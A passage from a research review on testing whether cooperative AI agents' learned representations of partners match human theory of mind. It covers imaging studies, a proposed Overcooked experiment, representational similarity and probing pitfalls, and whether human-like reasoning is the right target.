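Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, two regions associated with reward, tracked the difference between the experts' preferences. A network that included the right temporo-parietal junction, which researchers often link to thinking about other minds, responded more strongly to unexpected rewards when the model classified the other player as competing. People probably also won less often in those rounds, so surprise or effort, rather than attributing a hostile intention, could explain some of this difference.

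### Depth of thought in the brain

Xiang, Ray and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought*, looked for brain signals of nested reasoning, which off-belief learning and nested training try to build up in stages. They analysed 195 pairs playing ten rounds of a trust game. In each round, an investor received $20 and sent any part of it to a trustee. The amount sent tripled, and the trustee decided how much to give back.

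The researchers fitted a model in which players use Bayes' rule to estimate how much their partner cares about a fair split. A level-0 investor does this without simulating the partner's reasoning. A level-1 investor simulates a level-0 trustee, and a level-2 investor simulates a level-1 trustee. The model classified 102 investors as level 0, 49 as level 1 and 44 as level 2. Level-1 and level-2 investors both earned significantly more than level-0 investors, but did not differ significantly from each other in earnings.

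Two kinds of error can arise. Suppose an investor sends $10, which becomes $30, and expects $15 back but gets $9. The $6 shortfall is a first-order error, the difference between what the investor predicted and what the trustee did. If the investor also believed that the trustee expected to be sent $14, there is a second-order error of $4, the difference between that amount and the $10 sent. The investor can calculate the second-order error before the trustee responds, but only with a model of the trustee's model of the investor.

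Xiang, Ray and colleagues found that the striatum responded to large first-order errors in level-0 investors. Part of the striatum responded to large second-order errors in level-2 investors, and they found no such response at levels 0 and 1. This is some of the most specific evidence that people's brains handle beliefs about beliefs during an exchange, and it comes from adults, unlike the 1985 study of children that Biswas and colleagues cite. It doesn't show that people stop at level 2, because the model had no higher level to assign. Some investors may also be misclassified, since each made only ten choices.

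These imaging studies come closer than the mouse studies to measuring theory of mind, since they look for signals of an inferred intention or a belief about a belief. But none of the studies described here compares an artificial agent's partner latent with activity in a human brain. The card game and the trust game used explicit models with a few named quantities, such as the probability that the other player is cooperating, whereas a latent like the one in CECP has none, and nobody has scanned the people who played with CECP.

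## How to test a match directly, and what makes the test hard

None of the studies described so far measures both an agent's partner latent and people's estimates of the same partners at the same moments of play. Such an experiment would need no new technology, but it would be hard to design, because most of the obvious measures can show a match where there is none or miss one that exists.

### The experiment

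Mon-Williams and colleagues' version of Overcooked would suit the purpose. The player in charge assigns the partner to filling pots or to serving, and that one choice reveals a good deal about what the player thinks of the partner. The experiment would have five steps:

1. Build simulated partners with known properties, such as speed at each job, a preference for one pot, or a mistaken belief about what a pot contains. Vary these independently. If the fast partners all prefer the near pot, a latent that records only the preference will seem to record speed.
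2. Give people and the agent the same evidence. Some people play, and the agent's network then receives a recording of what they saw and did. Other people watch games that the agent played. If everyone simply played their own games, different estimates might only reflect different experiences.
3. Pause at fixed moments, perhaps every 30 seconds. Ask people how fast the partner is at each job, what it will do next and what it thinks is in the pot. Save the agent's latent at the same moments.
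4. Fit any probes on two-thirds of the partners and compare the agent with people on the rest.
5. Change the latent so that it represents a different kind of partner, and see whether the agent changes the assignment. The equivalent for people is to tell them something ("this one is slow at serving") and see how their assignments change.

Only the last step tests whether the latent plays the same role as a person's judgement. The earlier steps can show at most that the two contain similar information.

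*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys comparisons of this general kind across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. It describes five choices that researchers have to make: the data, the two systems, what to measure in each, how to turn the measurements into representations, and which function scores the agreement. The choice of scoring function can decide the result, as a very small example shows.

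### Four partners and six distances

Suppose there are four partners, each fast (1) or slow (0) at filling pots and at serving: all-fast (1, 1), filler (1, 0), server (0, 1) and all-slow (0, 0). People keep track of both speeds. The agent's latent is a single number, the filling speed minus the serving speed, so it is 1 for filler, −1 for server and 0 for both all-fast and all-slow.

A linear probe for the difference in speed is perfectly accurate on both the agent and the people, so they match by this test. In the agent, the difference is the latent itself, and in people it is the first number minus the second.

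Representational similarity gives the opposite answer. Four partners form six pairs, with these distances:

| Pair | Distance in the agent | Distance in people |
|---|---|---|
| All-fast and all-slow | 0 | 1.41 |
| Filler and server | 2 | 1.41 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1 | 1 |

The agent's average distance is 1, and only the first two pairs differ from it, one by −1 and the other by +1. People have the same distance for both of those pairs, so the two contributions to the correlation cancel, and the correlation between the agent's six distances and people's is 0.

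Both results are correct. The agent has what it needs to give a partner the better of two jobs, but it treats the all-fast and all-slow partners as identical. A person paired with the all-slow partner would probably take over some of its work, but this agent would have no reason to.

Predicting each representation from the other shows what the agent's latent is missing. People's two numbers predict the latent perfectly, but the latent predicts only half of the variance in people's numbers, because it doesn't distinguish all-fast from all-slow, and the best prediction for both is their average.

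Similarity measures can also err in the other direction, giving a low score when the information is present. Suppose the agent does record overall speed, but only a tenth as strongly as it records the difference. A noiseless probe can now recover both speeds exactly, yet the correlation between the distances rises only to about 0.09. Muttenthaler and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which one system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another does the reverse. Regression rates the two systems as identical, while representational similarity analysis rates them as very different. Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend using several measures and checking whether the conclusion holds across them.

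They also warn that the choice of data can hide a difference. Shape and texture usually go together in ordinary photographs, which may hide how much people and image-recognition networks rely on different features. An experiment without the all-fast and all-slow partners would have the same problem, because an agent that tracks one number and a person who tracks two can't be told apart using filler and server alone. Researchers can look for partners about whom the agent and people are most likely to disagree, and include many of them.

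A real experiment would need more than four partners. The usual significance test shuffles the partners' labels and recalculates the correlation. Four partners have only 24 possible orders, so the p-value could not fall below about 0.04. Twelve partners would give 66 pairwise distances and about 479 million possible orders.

### A template with exact beliefs

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in tasks without people or partners. They compared recurrent agents' latents with exact Bayesian beliefs, using tasks simple enough that they could calculate the right belief at every step.

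In one task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the treasure door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly reports the tiger's side 80% of the time in the easier version. The ideal belief is one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. It starts at 0.5 and rises to $0.8^2/(0.8^2+0.2^2)\approx0.94$ after two reports of "left". In a harder variant, the tiger also has a 10% chance of changing doors at each step.

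Kuo and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, both with a recurrent memory of 256 units that fed into a much narrower layer. One kind learned entirely from reward. In the other, the memory and the narrow layer learned only to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate network learned to choose actions from the narrow layer's output.

They then trained small networks to translate the agent's latent into the ideal belief and vice versa. The table gives the average squared error of each translation, multiplied by 100. The bandit is a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds.

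| Task and layer | Latent to belief: reward only | Latent to belief: prediction | Belief to latent: reward only | Belief to latent: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, recurrent memory | 1.19 | 0.71 | 11.43 | 21.37 |
| Bandit, narrow layer | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Moving tiger, recurrent memory | 0.01 | 0.04 | 29.50 | 14.39 |
| Moving tiger, narrow layer | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |

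An ordinary probe translates from latent to belief, and by this test the recurrent memories look excellent. The reverse translation, from belief to latent, fails for them because they also contain details of the past that no longer matter. With the moving tiger, the reward-only agent's narrow layer scores slightly higher on decoding than the prediction-trained agent's, but the reverse translation suggests that the prediction-trained layer is much closer to the ideal belief.

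Decoding worked well even on untrained networks. A random recurrent network tends to give each history its own hidden state, and a flexible translator can learn which belief goes with which state.

Kuo and colleagues describe the reverse error as a plain mean squared error, so it depends on how spread out the latent's values are. An agent whose latent had the same structure but a larger scale would have a larger error. Dividing the error by the latent's variance would remove this problem.

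Their other measure avoids this problem by translating a state from one system into the other, letting the second system act on it, and comparing the rewards. In the kitchen, researchers could translate a person's reported estimates into the agent's latent and let the agent continue playing. If its assignments stayed sensible, the person's estimates would contain what the agent needs to know about the partner. The translator would also need the state of the kitchen, which the latent stores but the person wasn't asked about.

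Exact beliefs would be useful in the kitchen as a third point of comparison. An agent and a person may agree only because both are right. If researchers know how they generated the partners, they can calculate what an ideal observer would conclude, then ask whether the agent and people still agree once they allow for that. For agent $A$, people $P$ and ideal observer $B$, the remaining correlation is

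$$r_{AP\cdot B}=\frac{r_{AP}-r_{AB}\,r_{PB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{PB}^2)}}$$

Suppose the agent's estimates correlate with the ideal ones at 0.9 and people's do at 0.8. If the agent's estimates correlated with people's at 0.72, the formula would give 0, so the correlation would be no evidence of anything beyond accuracy. At 0.80, the formula would give 0.31, which would mean the agent and people tend to make the same mistakes.

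The ideal observer can be computed only for simple partners. Kuo and colleagues used only tasks with tractable solutions, in which a belief consisted of at most ten numbers. If the partner also had beliefs about the player, the calculation would soon become intractable, as it did for interactive POMDPs.

### Finding out what people think

Researchers can record an agent's latent directly, but not a person's estimate of a partner. Cognitive scientists usually infer what people represent from what they do. Researchers have several ways to do this in the kitchen, each with a different weakness.

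Direct questions are the simplest method, but they impose the researcher's categories. Someone who is asked for two speeds will give two speeds, even if she thought of the partner as "the clumsy one". Asking how alike two partners seemed leaves the categories open and directly measures the distance between the partners in the person's mind. However, twelve partners would require 66 comparisons, each between two partners the person has to remember.

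Bets can encourage honest answers about what will happen next. Suppose a participant reports a probability $q$ that the partner will serve the soup, and earns $1-(1-q)^2$ dollars if it does and $1-q^2$ if it doesn't. A participant who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 79 cents from saying 0.7 and only 70 cents from claiming to be certain. Researchers could use the same rule for questions about a simulated partner's beliefs, because they know what they programmed it to believe.

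Any question may also change how people play, since it prompts them to think about a mind they might otherwise have ignored. Sohail and colleagues found that asking language models to predict an opponent changed the models' choices. A study can check for this effect by including a group who are never interrupted and comparing their assignments with everyone else's. If the two groups assign work differently, the reports describe people who have been made to reflect, not what people do when left alone, and so set a different standard.

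### Noise, and people who disagree

If people's answers are noisy, even a perfect model of their true estimates will correlate with those answers at less than 1. The highest correlation such a model can be expected to reach is called the noise ceiling.

One way to estimate it is to split the participants into two random halves, average the distances within each half, and correlate the two averages. If that correlation is $r$, the ceiling for the average of the whole group is

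$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

With $r=0.6$, the ceiling is 0.87, so an agent with a correlation of 0.65 has reached three-quarters of it. If $r$ were 0.2, the ceiling would be 0.58, and the researchers would need more participants before they could say much about any agent.

The formula assumes that people share one underlying view of the partners and differ only by random error, which may be false. Suppose half the participants notice only how fast a partner fills pots and the other half notice only how fast it serves. In the four-partner example, the first group sees no difference between all-fast and filler, and the second sees none between all-fast and server. Averaging the two groups gives a distance of 0.5 for four pairs and 1 for the other two. These averages correlate perfectly with the distances that people who track both speeds would give, even though no participant tracks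 both.

A high ceiling wouldn't reveal the mistake, because two large random halves would contain the same mixture of groups and agree closely. Comparing individuals would reveal it, because the distances for two people from different groups have a correlation of −0.5. Since an agent may match the average without matching any actual person, researchers should compare it with each participant separately and use how closely participants agree with one another as the standard.

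### Latents in different codes

If the same agent is trained twice, the two latents will usually look nothing alike, even if the two copies play identically. The units can be in a different order, or the whole internal space can be rotated, and later layers can compensate. Comparing distances within each space corrects for both differences but not for stretching, as we saw with the agent that had a faint record of overall speed.

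Fitting a translation between the two spaces corrects for stretching, but a sufficiently flexible translation can make almost any two spaces match. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that even linear regression is sometimes too flexible, and that a learned translation has to work on data not used to fit it. For partner latents, that data has to come from new partners. New episodes with familiar partners are too easy a test, because the translation may only have learned each partner's position.

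It also helps to compare both systems with the world. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) measures how similarly two agents represent the images they communicate about, and how closely each agent's representation follows the images themselves. In the kitchen, researchers would compare the agent's latent with people's estimates, and both with the partners' true settings.

The test is also hard because an estimate of a partner changes as evidence comes in, while similarity analysis normally gives each item one fixed representation. An agent and a person could end with the same view of every partner even if the agent reached it in five seconds and the person took two minutes. Researchers could detect this difference by repeating the comparison at each pause instead of averaging the whole game into a single vector.

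### Probes that learn too much, and information nobody uses

A probe can succeed by memorising its training data. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on two tasks. The first was to read a word's part of speech from a language model's internal activity. For the second, they gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict it. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which. The difference in accuracy between the two tasks is the probe's selectivity.

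| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The second probe is much better at memorising than the first, but in practice it does no better at the real task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the answer to the worry that a probe's accuracy reflects the probe's own capacity.

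The equivalent for partners is to assign each one a random speed, keep it the same in every episode, and measure how well a probe learns it. If probes learned random speeds nearly as well as the real speeds in Mon-Williams and colleagues' recordings, the original result would be weak evidence that the agent represents speed. The check takes little extra work because it needs no new games.

If partners mostly have false beliefs late in a game, a probe could also detect false beliefs just from how much of the game has passed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models' written reasoning by training a control probe on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The control probe can learn how common each label is at each position, but nothing about individual cases. Shuffling labels among games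 at the same time step would provide the same control for partners.

Control tasks are an imperfect check because accuracy on random labels depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. If an agent represents its partners very distinctly, a probe can memorise them more easily and might look unselective for that reason alone. Testing the probe on new partners avoids this problem.

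A successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information it decodes. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025), a discussion of alignment methods, cautions that representational methods may measure agreement on concepts that has little or nothing to do with how well a system performs its task. Researchers usually test whether the agent uses the information by deleting the direction the probe found and checking whether performance drops.

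*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026, not the Jiang who led the study of cooperating mice) shows that deleting a probe's direction from a network can leave the information in place. Jiang deleted the direction from networks trained on tasks such as counting nested brackets, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case he checked. Suppose a network stores a fact twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0,y)$. Performance collapses if the rest of the network also reads the first copy, but doesn't change if it reads the second. The information is still there in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needed it.

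Jiang instead removes one direction after another until no linear probe does better than guessing, then compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, accuracy fell by 71% and 89% in relative terms, against less than 3% for random directions. Deleting only a single direction had made some of the same representations look irrelevant. The method only removes information that a linear probe can read, so a network could still hold the fact in a more complicated form.

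In the kitchen, the procedure would erase every linear trace of the partner's serving speed and check whether the agent still assigns jobs well. This would show whether the agent needs the information, adding to the last step of the experiment, which changes the information instead of erasing it.

### Different minds behind the same actions

Some differences between partners leave no trace in what they do. Suppose a cook chooses between a near pot and a far one that may be broken. Let $b$ be the probability that the cook gives to the far pot working, $u$ the value of using it if it works, and $v$ the value of the near pot. A standard model of choice is

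$$P(\text{far pot})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(bu-v)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how reliably the cook picks the better option. A doubtful cook with $b=0.5$ and $u=20$ behaves exactly like a confident one with $b=1$ and $u=10$, because only the product matters. Watching for longer doesn't help. The two explanations give every action the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds wherever the prior put them. Doubling both values and halving $\beta$ changes nothing either, so a cook who cares a lot but is careless looks like one who cares less and is careful.

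An agent and a person could therefore predict this cook's actions equally well even if their models of why she avoids the far pot are completely different. At this point, it would be unfair to fault the agent for using the same latent for the doubtful cook and the confident one.

The best remedy is an event that changes one factor and leaves the others alone. If both cooks see the far pot boiling, the doubtful cook's value for it rises from 10 to 20, while the confident cook's stays at 10. An observer who attributes a cook's behaviour to a belief should therefore expect it to change, while one who attributes it to a preference should expect it to stay the same. Just after the cook sees the pot, researchers can ask people for their predictions and get the agent's predictions from its latent.

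The right answer before the pot boils is to be unsure, but people might favour one explanation because pots rarely break in real kitchens. An agent trained in a kitchen with many broken pots would learn a different prior. Its disagreement with people would then reflect its training and wouldn't show that it reasons differently. Giving people a few practice games with the same partners and pots would reduce the difference.

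### From simulated partners to people

A probe that works on simulated partners may fail on people, as the difficulties with CECP's three skill labels suggest. Researchers can measure how far each human game lies from the probe's training data and discard the probe's outputs for the most distant games, but the people who played those games may well be the most interesting to study.

Training the probes on human partners would be better, but their speeds at each task aren't known in advance. Experimenters can control the relative speeds at least partly by having the software add a delay whenever a particular player tries to serve. That player becomes slow at serving but remains fast at filling pots, and still hesitates, takes detours and presses wrong keys as people do. Experimenters can also create false beliefs, for instance by showing a player an out-of-date picture of a pot. A probe trained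 on one group of players slowed or misled in this way could then be tested on another.

The players' reactions would complicate this, because someone who notices that serving has become slow may start avoiding it, leaving the agent fewer attempts from which to judge its speed. This is another reason to compare the agent with human observers who have seen exactly the same game, and to treat the programmed delay only as a rough guide to the right answer.

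People may also act differently with a partner they know is an AI. Some of Carroll and colleagues' participants, for example, seemed to be testing the agent, which few people would do to a stranger. People who think of their partner as a machine might attribute habits to it where they would attribute intentions to a human, which would change the estimates the experiment is meant to collect.

Researchers can separate the effect of what the partner is from the effect of what people are told about it. Some participants would play with an agent and others with a person, and half of each group would be told that their partner is the other kind. If participants' estimates follow the description more than the partner's behaviour, researchers will know how much of a mismatch comes from the label. Deceiving participants raises ethical concerns, and a milder version tells everyone truthfully that the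 partner could be either. Results from people who believe they are playing with an agent matter more for practical use, where people will normally know what the agent is, while the other condition matters more for questions about human theory of mind, which developed among humans.

### Whether human reasoning is the right target

The main argument for testing for a match is that people might find an agent easier to understand if it modelled its partners the way they do. A cook who says "she's slow with the plates today" is describing one person's speed at one job. An agent whose latent can represent that could use the remark immediately and explain its own choices in the same terms. Hanabi players also gave low ratings to agents whose moves looked senseless, which suggests that people care about understanding an agent, apart from the score.

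Some experiments support the idea indirectly. Tucker, Zhou and Shah trained agents to adopt a fixed partner's internal representations so that the two could exchange information. They report that, in studies with hundreds of people, laypeople understood the resulting machines well enough to do well on team tasks and to predict when the machines would succeed or fail. The support is indirect because the work concerned how agents represent information in general, not how they model a partner's beliefs or abilities.

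Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, had 276 pairs of language models play eight games. In one, a player gave a one-word hint and the other guessed the secret word. According to their fitted model, the pairs with the most similar representations made about 66% more correct guesses than the least similar pairs. Pairs with similar representations also cooperated better in games about sharing money, but their stories and haiku were less original. The connection was strongest in the models' early layers, so Potter and colleagues suspect it comes from a shared sense of what words mean, which is much less than a shared model of a partner. The study included no people, and the 276 pairs include each of the 23 models paired with itself.

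One argument against matching human theory of mind is that human reasoning is limited. An agent that copied Keysar and colleagues' participants would sometimes fail to account for what its partner can't see. Agents can remember every move a partner has made and weigh the evidence properly, and it would be odd to train them not to. Kuo and colleagues' results support aiming for the ideal belief instead. When they moved their agents to a version of the moving-tiger task with more reliable information, the agent with the more Bayesian latent lost 15.9 points on average, which was close to the best achievable, while the other lost 25.6.

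A closer match to people also doesn't reliably make a system better. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that more accurate object-recognition models often agree less with human similarity judgements, and they conclude that similar representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for similar behaviour. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) reports a U-shaped relationship, in which the models most and least like people both learned well from a few examples, while those in between did worse. If something similar holds for partner latents, a modest improvement in the match could make an agent worse. The choice of which people to match also matters, since a latent fitted to expert gamers might misrepresent how everyone else sees a slow partner.

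The two sides are partly talking about different things. An agent can use human categories without making human mistakes. It could represent a partner's speed, goals and beliefs separately, as people seem to, and still estimate each more accurately than any person would. Most of the benefits of being understandable come from sharing the categories. Human mistakes still matter because a good partner has to anticipate them. If a person is likely to think the agent is heading for the plates when it isn't, the agent should know that, but it can predict the error without sharing it.

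An experiment could test whether shared categories help. Researchers could train two agents on the same partners, adding a loss to one agent that pulls the distances it represents between partners towards the distances people report. They would keep only pairs of agents that score equally well with simulated partners, then have people play with both. If the human-like agent's teammates could predict its assignments better, correct it faster or earn higher scores, the added loss would have helped. If they did no better, a latent that records only the difference between two speeds may be enough for a good kitchen partner.
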